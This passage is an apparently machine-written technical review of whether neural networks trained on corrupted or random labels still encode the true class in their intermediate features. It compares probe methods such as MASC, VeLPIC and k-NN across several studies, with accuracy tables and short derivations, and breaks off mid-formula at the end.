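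The final version combines classifiers from several late layers. It uses 1,000 extra pictures with noisy labels to choose how much weight each layer gets, so the method needs no true labels. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 60% of the training labels changed to a wrong class.

| Classifier | DenseNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own output | 55.42% | 39.96% |
| Gaussian, plain means | 60.14% | 42.76% |
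| Gaussian, means of the tightest subsets | 67.67% | 44.87% |
| The same, combined over several layers | 75.45% | 54.57% |

For DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the features of many earlier ones, all three steps contribute to the gain of 20 points. In the ResNet, two thirds of the gain comes from adding earlier layers. Using plain class means on the penultimate features adds less than 5 points in either network, so averaging explains only part of the improvement. With correct labels, the new classifiers perform about as well as the networks' own output layers.

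Lee and colleagues also prove that their subset method converges to the true mean as the number of examples grows, whereas the plain mean shrinks in proportion to the share of wrong labels. The proof requires the mislabeled pictures to be more spread out than the correct ones and to make up less than about half of each labeled class. The second condition fails at 60% noise. Only 40% of the pictures labeled "cat" are cats, so a subset containing more than half of those pictures must include many mislabeled ones. The theorem therefore does not cover the improvement found in experiments at that noise level.

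The size of the gain depended heavily on the type of label error. When 40% of the labels in each class were changed to one particular other class, the Gaussian classifier raised the DenseNet's accuracy from 56.29% to 86.42%. When the labels came from a weak image classifier that got 32% of them wrong, accuracy rose only from 67.24% to 68.33%. A weak classifier mislabels pictures that resemble the wrong class, and averaging does not remove those errors. All these accuracies were measured on new pictures, so they do not show how many of the wrong training labels the Gaussian classifier would correct.

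### MASC, a probe based on angles

Ketha and Ramaswamy designed their own probe for the 2025 experiments. Their minimum angle subspace classifier (MASC) represents each class by a set of directions in feature space and not by a single mean. For a chosen layer, it works as follows:

1. Run all training pictures through the network and sort their features by assigned label.
2. For each class, add the negative of every feature list, so that the data are centered on zero.
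3. Use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these data vary most, and keep enough of them to cover 99% of the variance. They span the subspace of that class.
4. Project the features of a new picture onto each subspace and measure the angle between the features and their projection.
5. Return the class with the smallest angle.

No step adjusts the probe to get more training labels right. The labels only determine which pictures go into which subspace.

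In a 2026 follow-up, Ketha and Ramaswamy prove that MASC is a quadratic classifier. The cosine of the angle in step 4 is the length of the projection divided by the length of x. The length of x is the same for every class, so the smallest angle belongs to the longest projection. If v₁, ..., vₖ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace of a class, the squared length of the projection is

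(x · v₁)² + ... + (x · vₖ)².

This sum contains squares and products of the features, so the boundaries between classes can be curved. It is therefore unclear whether a linear probe or a later layer of the network could recover the same information.

The averaging argument also applies to MASC. Principal component analysis finds its directions from the average of x xᵀ, the table of products of every pair of features. If features depend only on the true class, the average table for pictures labeled "cat" is again a mixture of the tables for cats and for all pictures, with weights 1 − p and p. The directions typical of cats remain, but a subspace that covers 99% of the variance must also include directions from other classes, so the classes' subspaces become more alike. This may be why smaller subspaces, even those with a single direction, often did better on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set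 of small clothing pictures. On CIFAR-100, the 99% setting was better at p = 20% and 40%.

To test whether the curved boundaries were necessary, Ketha and Ramaswamy built a linear counterpart, the vector linear probe intermediate-layer classifier (VeLPIC). It keeps only the first direction for each class. A direction and its opposite fit the doubled data equally well, so VeLPIC uses the one along which the class's training pictures have a positive average. It predicts the class whose direction v has the largest product x · v, without squaring. In many layers features cannot be negative, so the first direction should be close to that of the class mean. VeLPIC then does almost the same thing as choosing the class mean with the smallest angle to x. Because VeLPIC is linear, its directions can also replace the weights of the network's output layer.

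### Comparing the probes

VeLPIC often gave higher test accuracy than MASC, especially at high corruption degrees, so a probe can find much of the true-class information without curved boundaries. The main exception was ResNet-18, where MASC did much better in the early layers, which have 16,384 features. Ketha and Ramaswamy point out that another linear probe might close that gap.

Logistic regression usually did worse than VeLPIC, and almost always did late in training at high corruption. Its results against MASC were mixed and depended on the layer. In most of the networks, it had at least one layer where it was roughly as inaccurate on new pictures as the network itself. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that this happens because logistic regression is trained to match the corrupted labels, as the network is, and the proofs about convex losses support this explanation. But they fitted it for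 only 20 epochs with one learning rate, so the comparison does not rule out that a better-regularized version would do better.

The 2025 paper also tested LDA, its quadratic version, the nearest class mean and a five-neighbor vote. It describes all of them as roughly comparable in test accuracy, with none consistently best. The nearest class mean was generally better than MASC in the convolutional networks, but MASC did better in most layers of the fully connected MNIST network and the CIFAR-100 network at p = 20% and 40%.

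Five neighbors are too few for a fair test of k-NN at high noise, as they were in the experiments of Kong and colleagues. At p = 80%, the vote returns the true class only about 42% of the time, even if all five neighbors belong to that class.

### Accuracy on new pictures

The next table gives test accuracies from the 2025 paper, first for the network and then for MASC on its best layer. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained each network without explicit regularization until it fitted nearly all its labels or reached 500 epochs. An MLP is a fully connected network, AlexNet is an early deep convolutional network, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes.

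| Network and dataset | p = 20% | p = 40% | p = 60% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 87% → 97% | 73% → 96% | 54% → 95% | 32% → 83% |
| CNN, MNIST | 88% → 96% | 69% → 95% | 47% → 94% | 28% → 85% |
| CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 78% → 84% | 61% → 82% | 43% → 80% | 26% → 74% |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 49% → 53% | 40% → 50% | 31% → 45% | 20% → 32% |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 60% → 62% | 46% → 49% | 31% → 39% | 18% → 29% |
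| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 67% → 67% | 52% → 62% | 34% → 58% | 20% → 44% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 28% → 38% | 21% → 31% | 10% → 16% | 3.4% → 5.0% |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 10% → 12% | 5% → 8% | 2% → 3% | 0.7% → 0.8% |

The MLP on MNIST at p = 80% classifies about a third of new digits correctly (32% in the paper's table, 34% in its text), while a probe fitted on the same corrupted labels classifies 83% correctly.

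The paper mostly reports relative gains, which can be misleading. It lists a 159.93% improvement for this MLP because the gain of 51 points is 1.6 times the network's original 32%. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100 at p = 80%, it lists a 45% improvement, but accuracy rises only from 3.4% to 5.0%. Both networks had fitted at least 99% of their training labels, so incomplete memorization does not explain the difference. A likely reason is that CIFAR-100 has far fewer pictures per class for estimating a subspace.

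For p between 20% and 80%, the best layer was more accurate than the network in every case except ResNet-18 at p = 20%, where the network scored 67.39% and the best layer 67.11%. At higher corruption the probe is more accurate, mainly because its accuracy falls more slowly, from 67% to 44%, while the network's falls from 67% to 20%. At p = 100%, where the class means coincide, Ketha and Ramaswamy do not claim an advantage for MASC in any network.

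These figures slightly overstate the probe's accuracy, because the best layer was chosen using the test pictures' true labels. Someone with only corrupted labels should still be able to choose the layer when the errors are random, by picking the one whose probe agrees most often with equally noisy labels on held-out pictures. A probe with true accuracy a agrees with those labels at an expected rate of (1 − p)a + p/K, which rises with a, so the layer with the best agreement is also the most accurate, apart from sampling error.

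### How many wrong labels the probe corrects

To find out what happened to the memorized pictures, we need the recovery rate. The paper's main text gives only MASC's accuracy on the true labels of the whole training set, which sets a minimum. If c is the share of labels that changed and A is the accuracy, then

recovery rate ≥ (A − (1 − c)) / c.

At p = 40% with ten classes, 36% of the labels are wrong (c = 36%). MASC scored over 90% on a middle layer of the MNIST MLP, so it recovered the true class for at least 72% of the mislabeled digits, even if all its errors were on those digits. On the Fashion-MNIST network it scored about 85%, so it recovered the true class for at least about 58% of the mislabeled images.

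MASC scored about 60% with AlexNet on CIFAR-100 at p = 40%. With 100 classes, 60.4% of the labels are still correct at that corruption level, so the score does not guarantee that MASC recovered the true class of any mislabeled example.

An appendix to the 2025 paper lets us check these minimums. Ketha and Ramaswamy used MASC to relabel the training set and counted how many wrong labels it corrected, which gives the recovery rate directly. They used the layer with the best accuracy on a held-out part of the test set and left out ResNet-18.

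| Network and dataset | p = 20% | p = 40% | p = 60% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, MNIST | 93.7% | 91.3% | 87.6% | 72.1% |
| CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 81.4% | 79.2% | 76.2% | 66.2% |
| MLP, MNIST | 77.6% | 38.7% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 17.7% | 11.5% | 12.3% | 5.5% |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 5.9% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

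The first two rows are the best evidence in these experiments that mislabeled pictures can keep the features of their true class. Incomplete memorization explains little of this result. At p = 40%, the CNN had fitted 98.6% of its MNIST labels and 97.9% of its Fashion-MNIST labels. Even if every label it missed was a wrong one, the missed labels would account for only 4% and 6% of the mislabeled pictures. The measured 79% for Fashion-MNIST is well above the calculated minimum of 58% because the minimum assumes that MASC classified every correctly labeled picture correctly, but it misclassified 8% of them.

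In the other rows, high accuracy on new pictures often comes with a low recovery rate. MASC raised AlexNet's test accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 21% to 31% at p = 40%, but it corrected fewer than 1 in 200 wrong labels. On the MNIST MLP at p = 80%, it classified 83% of new digits correctly but recovered the true class for 8% of the mislabeled training digits. Ketha and Ramaswamy note that better generalization need not come with better performance on the training set, and they leave the reason as an open question.

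One possible reason is that MASC memorizes labels itself. Each mislabeled picture helps define the subspace of its assigned class, much as a training picture is its own nearest neighbor in a k-NN vote. With 500 pictures per class and up to 4,096 features, a subspace that covers 99% of the variance can contain almost all of each feature vector used to build it. A mislabeled picture's angle to its assigned class's subspace is then close to zero, even if its features are typical of its true class.

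Another experiment by Ketha and Ramaswamy, meant to show that normally trained networks have a hidden ability to memorize, suggests how much this matters. They trained networks on correct labels and then built MASC from shuffled ones, so the features could not have adapted to the shuffled labels. Yet on CIFAR-100 at p = 40%, MASC matched the shuffled labels 70% more often than AlexNet itself did. AlexNet matched about 60% of them, because that share was still correct, so MASC must have reproduced practically all of them in at least one layer. By the same calculation, it reproduced about 97% for the MLP on CIFAR-10 and 91% for the CNN. The low recovery rates in these rows are therefore weak evidence that the features no longer contain the true class. A fairer test would exclude each picture from the subspaces used to classify it.

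This explanation does not work for the MLP on MNIST. When that network was trained on correct labels, MASC matched slightly fewer of the shuffled labels than the network did at p = 40%, so the probe memorized almost nothing. The 39% recovery rate in the network that memorized the wrong labels therefore probably means that the features of many mislabeled digits had moved toward their assigned class. But this figure is for the layer where MASC worked best on new digits, and its accuracy on the true training labels there works out at 78%. In the middle layer where that accuracy was over 90%, MASC still assigned at least 72% of the mislabeled digits to their true class.

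## When does the true class disappear from the features?

A probe fitted on corrupted labels can fail because the features no longer separate the classes, or because the labels are too noisy for the probe to find a separation that remains. Fitting the probe with true labels rules out the second cause. Ketha and Ramaswamy did this with MASC on the same frozen networks as before. The table compares MASC fitted with corrupted labels and with true labels on new pictures, using whichever layer did best, as p rises from 20% to 80%. The last column gives the test accuracy of the same kind of network trained on correct labels.

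| Network and dataset | MASC with corrupted labels | MASC with true labels | Network trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 97% → 83% | 97% → 96% | 98% |
| CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 84% → 74% | 84% → 80% | 91% |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 53% → 32% | 54% → 48% | 56% |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 62% → 29% | 62% → 44% | 75% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 67% → 44% | 69% → 66% | 80% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 38% → 5% | 39% → 15% | 37% |
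| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 12% → 0.8% | 13% → 2.3% | 16% |

On ResNet-18, the probe fitted to corrupted labels lost 23 points of accuracy, but the probe fitted to true labels lost fewer than 4, so most of the decline came from the labels used to fit the probe. On AlexNet with CIFAR-100, the features also became less useful. Fitting the probe to true labels tripled its accuracy at p = 80%, but accuracy with true labels still fell from 39% to 15% as the noise increased.

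The best layer can change with the noise level, so the best layer's score may stay steady even if a late layer collapses and an earlier one takes its place.

True labels also make it harder to study the mislabeled training pictures. When built with true labels, MASC gave the right class for 99% of the mislabeled pictures in the CIFAR-10 MLP, but for only about half of new pictures. As with the shuffled labels, MASC could largely reproduce the labels of the pictures it was built from. For this reason, most of the evidence below comes from new pictures.

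### Training on labels that are entirely random

Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, trained networks at p = 100% and tested the features with a k-NN probe. The probe classified each new picture by a vote among the true labels of the 20 training pictures whose features were nearest. Their network was a ResNet-18 without its output layer (the encoder), followed by a small fully connected network with one hidden layer (the projector).

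On CIFAR-10, the encoder's features gave 40.6% accuracy before training and 12.4% after the network had fitted all the random labels, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Training had removed class information that the untrained network passed along from the pixels. In VGG11, a convolutional network without shortcut connections, accuracy fell from 44.3% to 15.0%.

Anagnostidis and colleagues also probed the ResNet-18 at successive depths. Its convolutional layers form four stages.

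| Layer | Before training | After fitting random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 36.9% | 34.3% |
| Stage 2 | 36.4% | 33.5% |
| Stage 3 | 36.5% | 30.4% |
| Stage 4 | 36.2% | 14.9% |
| Encoder output | 40.2% | 12.4% |
| Projector, hidden layer | 38.4% | 10.5% |
| Class scores | 24.2% | 10.5% |

The first two stages lost about 3 points each, and most of the loss occurred between stages 3 and 4. This fits the earlier ResNet-18 result, in which mislabeled pictures' neighbors at the penultimate layer came from the assigned class.

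MASC with true labels gave much higher test accuracy for some networks trained at p = 100%. Ketha and Ramaswamy report 95% for the MLP on MNIST, 69% for the CNN on Fashion-MNIST and 4% for AlexNet on CIFAR-100, while the networks' own test accuracy was about chance.

The two papers agree where their datasets overlap. On CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1% accuracy, Anagnostidis and colleagues found 5.0% for ResNet-18 and 6.0% for VGG11, close to the other paper's 4% for AlexNet. The high scores come from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which Anagnostidis and colleagues did not test. Pictures of the same class look much more alike in these two datasets than in CIFAR-10, so a probe can tell the classes apart even if the network does less to separate them.

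The layer also matters for Fashion-MNIST, where the 69% comes from the output of the convolutional layers, before three fully connected layers. That network had also fitted only 83% of its random labels. Neither fact explains the MLP's 95% on MNIST, which comes from its last hidden layer after it had fitted every label. Its features may have kept the true class because the digits are easy to separate, because the network is very wide, or both.

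The papers also used different probes. Ketha and Ramaswamy ran a k-NN probe alongside MASC on most of their networks, but they fitted it with the corrupted labels, which contain no information about the classes at p = 100%. They also give no ResNet-18 result at p = 100%, so their 66% at p = 80% can't be compared directly with the 12.4%. At p = 80%, 28% of the cats still carry the label "cat", so features that distinguish cats still help the network fit its training labels.

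### What remains in the early layers

The early stages of the ResNet-18 barely got worse at separating the classes, even though training on random labels did not reward them for it. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) found that under such training, the first layer's weights take on the statistics of the images.

A filter in the first convolutional layer processes small patches of the image. Principal component analysis, which MASC applies to features, can also find the main directions of variation among these patches, such as overall brightness. Maennel and colleagues proved that after training on random labels, the first layer's weights have the same principal directions as the inputs, on average over training runs. The proof assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centered on zero and that the initial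 weights favor no direction. Random labels don't favor one either, so any special directions must come from the data. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the directions also matched approximately for real image patches, even when the network was trained on correct labels.

The theorem does not specify how strongly the weights vary along each direction. In the experiments, this variation first rose and then fell as the variance of the data along the direction increased. Maennel and colleagues suggest that directions with more data variance receive larger training updates, but that the network has to reduce its weights along the directions with the most variance to keep them from dominating the rest.

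VGG16 networks pre-trained on 20,000 randomly labeled CIFAR-10 images then learned 25,000 different images faster than networks trained from scratch. The advantage remained after Maennel and colleagues rescaled the pre-trained weights to their original size. To find its source, they replaced the first-layer filters of a small CNN with random ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the trained filters. This reproduced almost all of the advantage, so the advantage did not depend on what any individual filter had learned.

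They then built filters for three convolutional layers from the principal directions of each layer's inputs, without using labels. After 100 training steps on real labels, a network with these filters had 40% test accuracy, compared with 31% for one with ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps, the gap had shrunk to three percentage points (56% against 53%).

Later layers could have the opposite effect. With a different initial weight scale and number of random classes, pre-training slowed learning on the second task. Many units in the later layers then responded to few or no pictures, which left less of the network available for learning. The slowdown was smaller in wider networks. Maennel and colleagues measured the speed of later training, not probe accuracy, but their results make it plausible that early layers stay useful because they represent general properties of pictures, whatever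 the labels.

In *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions*, Ortego, Arazo and colleagues (2019) found a similar difference between early and late layers when only some labels were wrong. They trained a variant of ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes, using pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They then froze the network and fitted a linear probe after each of its four blocks to distinguish 25 ImageNet classes that the network had never trained on. This tests whether the features are useful for pictures in general, so it gives little evidence about the mislabeled pictures or even the 100 original classes.

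In most settings, label noise lowered the probe's accuracy only after the fourth block, even though the network had fitted the wrong labels. When 80% of the labels were uniformly random wrong ones, accuracy fell after every block, including the first. Those labels still contained a clear signal about the true class, because a fifth of them were correct and each wrong class received less than 1% of the pictures of any true class.

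Ketha and Ramaswamy's ResNet-18 kept the true class better at a similar noise level, but the comparison is only rough. Their probe was tested on the ten classes in the training set, and its input in the early layers had up to 16,384 features. Ortego and colleagues first averaged each block's features over the whole image, which discards information about where things are.

### Network size

A wide network can fit wrong labels with smaller changes to its features, because each unit has to contribute less. In the very wide networks of Umar and colleagues, moderate label noise barely changed the arrangement of new pictures at the penultimate layer. The results for smaller networks were more complicated.

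Umar and colleagues compared features learned from correct labels with features learned from noisy ones by computing the information imbalance between them in both directions. The set that better predicts neighbors in the other is more informative. In networks too small to fit all the labels, the features learned from noisy labels were slightly more informative, and the researchers suggest that noise acts as a regularizer in these networks. Once the networks were large enough to fit the wrong labels, the features learned from correct labels were more informative. This difference nearly vanished in the widest networks.

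The number of units also affected how reproducible the features were. Umar and colleagues trained networks on the same noisy labels from different starting weights and compared their features. The networks' features predicted each other worst near the interpolation threshold, where test error also peaked. Beyond the threshold, reproducibility and test error both improved. The features of the widest networks became almost interchangeable, but test error stayed higher than without label noise.

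They then trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST with entirely random labels. They increased the number of weights and training images together, keeping about 5, 20 or 30 weights per image. They fitted a classifier to the resulting features using true labels. It did worse on new images than the same classifier fitted to the features of an untrained network. The gap was smaller at the higher ratios but never disappeared.

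Ketha and Ramaswamy's MNIST network has about 90 weights per training digit. By this pattern, fitting random labels should do little harm to its features, which agrees with the 95%. However, the ratio can't be a general rule, because a ResNet-18 has more than 200 weights per CIFAR-10 picture, yet its late features lost nearly all class information. Umar and colleagues tested random labels only in shallow networks on MNIST. They also take the resemblance between very wide networks as a sign that their features are close to random ones, so features that survive noise may not have been learned.

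### How data augmentation reversed the result

When Anagnostidis and colleagues added data augmentation, the same ResNet-18 that had fallen to 12.4% reached 76.2%, still with entirely random labels. Each time a picture came up in training, they cropped it at random and sometimes flipped it, changed its colors or turned it gray. A cat labeled "dog" kept that label however it was cropped or flipped. The researchers also blended pairs of pictures, along with their labels.

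After training, the network still gave the random label for every unaltered training picture. But its features now scored far above the 40.6% measured before training, and not very far below the 83.6% from training with correct labels and no augmentation. The effect was also large in the other settings.

| Network and dataset | Before training | Random labels | Random labels with augmentation | Correct labels |
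|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 40.6% | 12.4% | 76.2% | 83.6% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 44.3% | 15.0% | 71.9% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 16.6% | 5.0% | 42.7% | 50.5% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | 18.9% | 6.0% | 46.4% | 51.2% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 4.6% | 2.4% | 33.4% | 38.3% |
| VGG11, Tiny ImageNet | 5.4% | 1.2% | 29.4% | 34.6% |

Two linear probes were fitted to each layer of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, one with the true labels and one with the random labels. The random-label probe stayed at chance throughout the encoder. Its accuracy rose sharply in the projector, where the true-label probe's accuracy fell. The network had stored the random labels in its last layers and built useful features in the rest. Training with augmentation took far longer than training without it. For about 3,000 epochs, neither the fit to the random labels nor the true-label probe's accuracy improved,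 and then both rose quickly.

Augmentation tells the network which pictures belong together, because all versions of a cat picture share a label, but Anagnostidis and colleagues showed that this does not fully explain its effect. They took 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and gave each one 50 "augmentations" that were actually different photographs from the same class. With correct labels, this ideal augmentation gave 82.7% accuracy. With random labels, where all 50 photographs shared the random label of the original, accuracy was 12.4%. Ordinary crops and color changes of the same 1,000 pictures gave 54.7%.

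Their explanation depends on the network's capacity, the number of separate pictures it can memorize in a given number of training steps. A ResNet-18 can memorize 50,000 pictures one by one, which is also the total in 1,000 groups of 50 photographs. Random crops and color changes produce too many versions to memorize separately, so the network has to find what the versions of a picture have in common and attach the random label to that.

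They tested the first part by making a fixed number of altered copies of each picture and giving every copy its own random label. As the number of copies grew, the network took longer to fit the labels, and eventually it couldn't fit them within about 980,000 training steps. When all copies of a picture shared a label instead, the features improved as the number of copies grew, eventually overtook those of the untrained network, and then leveled off.

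To check the second part, they measured how much the features change when a picture is altered:

I = (average distance between two versions of the same picture) / (average distance between different pictures).

The value is based on distances between features, and 0 means that altering a picture doesn't change its features. It was 0.87 before training, 0.99 after training on random labels, and 0.68 after training on random labels with augmentation. At 0.99, the features of two versions of the same cat picture were on average about as far apart as those of two unrelated pictures.

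The measure does not fully explain why the features separate cats from dogs. A network trained on correct labels without augmentation had a value of 0.91, worse than the untrained network's, but its k-NN accuracy was 83.6%. A network could also treat all versions of one cat picture alike without treating different cats alike. Anagnostidis and colleagues point to work on self-supervised learning, where networks train without labels and similar alterations produce features that group by class. The reason is still debated there too.

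Augmentation also brings in outside knowledge, because someone has to decide that a flipped or recolored cat is still a cat. Maennel and colleagues left it out of their experiments because they considered it a weak form of supervision. The 76.2% is therefore not evidence that random labels alone can produce good features.

### Does the network suit the task better than the noise?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, propose that a network's features still carry the true class after training on wrong labels if its architecture makes the true task easy to learn. They call this fit between architecture and task alignment. To measure it, they split the task into steps and the network into matching modules, and ask how many examples each module needs to learn its step. A network is well aligned with a task if even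 the module that needs the most examples needs few. They measure the quality of the features by fitting a linear model to them on a small set of correctly labeled examples and testing it on new ones.

Their clearest experiments use graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by connections. The task is to find the largest number of connections that any node has:

f(G) = max over nodes u of Σ 1, summed over the neighbors of u.

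One of their networks computes

h(G) = MLP₂(max over nodes u of Σ MLP₁(u, v), summed over the neighbors v of u).

This "max-sum" network is very well aligned with the task because its architecture already contains the sum and the maximum. MLP₁ only has to return 1 for every neighbor, and MLP₂ only has to pass the result on.

Li and colleagues then added a random number to every training label. When these numbers averaged zero, the max-sum network still predicted new graphs accurately. When they averaged 10, its test error was large, but its features remained good. Although every label was wrong, a plot of the training graphs' features showed that their main direction of variation followed the true answer almost linearly.

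A network trained to minimize squared error moves toward the average label, which here is the true answer plus 10. Its output is wrong by about 10 for every graph, and a linear model can correct that by subtracting a constant. "100% noise" is therefore much milder here than it is for random class labels. The low error under zero-average noise suggests that the network averaged out the random numbers instead of memorizing them.

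A second type of noise replaced the correct answer with a different property of the graph, the largest value among the nodes' own features. For this experiment, Li and colleagues added two networks that suit the wrong labels better. DeepSet processes each node separately and ignores the connections. The "max-max" network can't easily count because it takes a maximum over neighbors, where the max-sum network takes a sum. As they had predicted, the networks aligned with the noise kept less useful features than the one aligned with the task.

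They also prove a version of the claim. Suppose the true label and the wrong label both depend on the input only through some shared intermediate quantity h(x), and the true label is a linear function of it. Then a network that learns good features from correct labels will also learn them from the noisy ones. This covers noise in which the wrong label depends only on the true class, but not a separate random label for every picture, because such a label is unrelated to the true class. The ResNet-18 of Anagnostidis and colleagues suits CIFAR-10 well, and its late features still collapsed under random labels. A suitable architecture therefore isn't enough if neither the labels nor augmentation pushes the network toward features that reflect the true class.

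### Replacing the final layers

Li and colleagues trained networks on noisy labels in the ordinary way, then replaced the final layers with a linear model fitted using correct labels for 10% of the data. On standard image datasets, this consistently raised the test accuracy of convolutional networks but barely helped fully connected ones.

To test whether convolutional networks always have better features, Li and colleagues made CIFAR-Easy, which consists of CIFAR-10 pictures with new labels that suit a fully connected network. This reversed the order, with the fully connected networks gaining more under all three types of noise they tried. In some settings, both kinds of network had similarly poor test accuracy before the replacement, so their outputs didn't show which one had useful features.

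The same thing happened with DivideMix, a training method that tries to identify mislabeled pictures and treat them as unlabeled. At 90% noise on CIFAR-Easy, fully connected networks trained with DivideMix had poor test accuracy, but replacing their final layers made it nearly perfect. The features of convolutional networks were useful only at lower noise levels.

The type of noise mattered at least as much as the amount. The next table gives test accuracy for DivideMix with 80% of the labels wrong or randomly redrawn. In symmetric noise the new label is random, while in asymmetric noise it depends on the true class.

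| Dataset and noise | DivideMix | With new final layers, 10 correct labels per class | With new final layers, 50 (CIFAR-100) or 500 (CIFAR-10) per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 92.9% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 56.2% | 88.7% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 59.6% | 58.5% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric | 0.2% | 73.8% | 76.1% |

The 0.2% is well below the 1% expected from guessing. If most pictures of one class are labeled as one particular other class, the network can learn to separate the classes well but give them the wrong names. Ten correct labels per class are then enough to fix the names. Li and colleagues found that the quality of the features closely followed the mutual information between the noisy and the true labels, which is higher for asymmetric noise at the same noise level.

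With symmetric noise, there was little room for improvement because the output was already about as good as the features allowed. Those two rows also include extra steps, since Li and colleagues chose which pictures to label correctly and added others with the network's own predictions as labels. DivideMix is designed to prevent memorization, so the table shows how much class information the features can gain from training on noisy labels, not how much remains after a network has memorized them.

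## How long does the true class stay readable as training continues?

Most of the probe results so far come from networks at the end of training. The gap between probe and network could be stable, or the features could also be losing the true class, but more slowly. To follow the gap over time, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) saved copies of their networks during training and fitted new probes to each copy, for seven combinations of network and dataset.

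### The first 500 epochs

Ketha and Ramaswamy saved the untrained network, then a copy every two epochs up to epoch 20 and every five after that, or every ten for AlexNet. Training again ended at a near-perfect fit or after 500 epochs. At each checkpoint, they rebuilt their angle-based probes, MASC and VeLPIC, from the corrupted labels, and they averaged the results over three runs. They scored the probes on new pictures, so the curves don't show how long the true class of the mislabeled training pictures stays readable.

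At corruption degrees from 20% to 80%, most of the networks followed the same pattern. The network's test accuracy and MASC's rose together over the first epochs, with curves that largely overlap, and both peaked early. The network's accuracy then fell steeply, while MASC's accuracy on the best layers fell less and leveled off higher. For example, the MNIST MLP at p = 80% ended training with 32% accuracy, compared with 83% for MASC.

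The gap opens because the network loses more accuracy in later training than the MASC probe does, not because the features improve. The probe is also most accurate early on and usually loses some accuracy afterward. On some layers, it does worse than the network itself. It usually did best on the layers with the most features, though the CNN on CIFAR-10 was an exception at lower noise.

VeLPIC leveled off well above MASC in many layers, but MASC stayed higher in the early layers of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST CNNs and in the later layers of both MLPs. On Fashion-MNIST, MASC's results alone might have suggested that the CNN's later layers had lost much of the class information, but VeLPIC recovered about as much from those layers as MASC did from the early ones.

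Logistic regression gave less favorable results. In most of the networks, its accuracy in one or two layers rose and fell with the network's own. In other layers it leveled off, but often at a lower accuracy than the two angle-based probes, for example in the CIFAR-10 CNN at high noise. It did better than MASC in the early layers of the MLPs, the CIFAR-10 CNN and AlexNet, and worse in their later layers. In the other three networks, it did worse in the early layers and better in the later ones. Because a logistic regression probe can learn the wrong labels just as the output layer does, a drop in its accuracy is weak evidence that the features have lost the true class.

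ResNet-18 was the main exception. MASC did best on the network's first two measured layers, just before and just after the first residual block (a group of layers with a shortcut connection). At high noise, MASC's accuracy on these layers before any training already exceeded the network's best test accuracy at any epoch. During training, it stayed almost flat in the first layer, and in the second it rose slightly and then stayed flat. In the later layers, none of the three probes did better than the network, so the true class stayed readable longest in the first two layers, where training had improved its readability least.

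The stopping rule also limits what the plateau can show. For a network that fitted its labels quickly, the curve ends at about the time memorization is complete, so it gives little evidence about what would happen with further training.

### A steady probe on deteriorating features

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) studied a network trained with label noise. Its test accuracy rose, fell, and then recovered, which is double descent over training time rather than network width. During training, they fitted a strongly regularized linear probe to the penultimate features. The probe predicted the true labels more accurately than the network did on both training and test pictures. Its test accuracy stayed about level while the network's fell.

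Two other measures got worse in the same period, which suggests that the features were harmed as well as the readout. The first was the critical dimension, roughly the number of random directions the features must be projected onto for a linear classifier to have an even chance of separating the classes. A higher number means that the classes are more tangled, and it rose as test accuracy fell.

A two-dimensional example from the paper shows why a probe can miss this. Suppose that the features of cats and dogs form two clouds, centered at +μ and −μ on the horizontal axis. Each cloud has horizontal spread σ₁ and vertical spread σ₂. The best linear classifier looks only at the horizontal position and has accuracy Φ(μ/σ₁), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A classifier that looks along a line at angle θ to the horizontal has accuracy

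Φ( μ |cos θ| / √(σ₁² cos² θ + σ₂² sin² θ) ).

With μ = 2 and σ₁ = 1, the best classifier is right 97.7% of the time, whatever the vertical spread σ₂. A classifier that uses a direction 45 degrees from the best one is right 92% of the time if σ₂ is 1, but only 65% if σ₂ is 5. A probe that finds the best direction scores the same in both cases, although far fewer directions separate the classes well when σ₂ is 5.

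The second measure was how well the similarities between features match the labels. It is high if pictures with the same label have similar features and pictures with different labels do not. Under some simplifying assumptions, it is proportional to how fast a new output layer would initially learn from those features. This match declined while test accuracy fell. In the recovery phase, as the network got better at classifying new pictures, the penultimate-layer features of the training pictures came to match the assigned labels better than the true ones.

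Chou and colleagues found neither the fall and recovery nor these warning signs when they trained without label noise. They examined only the last hidden layer, so earlier layers may have behaved differently.

### Why neural collapse would erase the true class

If the features keep moving toward an arrangement by assigned label, the end point is neural collapse, with the penultimate features of all training pictures that share a label at one point, their mean. With ten labels, the directions from the overall mean to the ten label means end up equally far apart, with a cosine of −1/9 between any two. The usual measure of the convergence is

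NC1 = (1/K) trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺),

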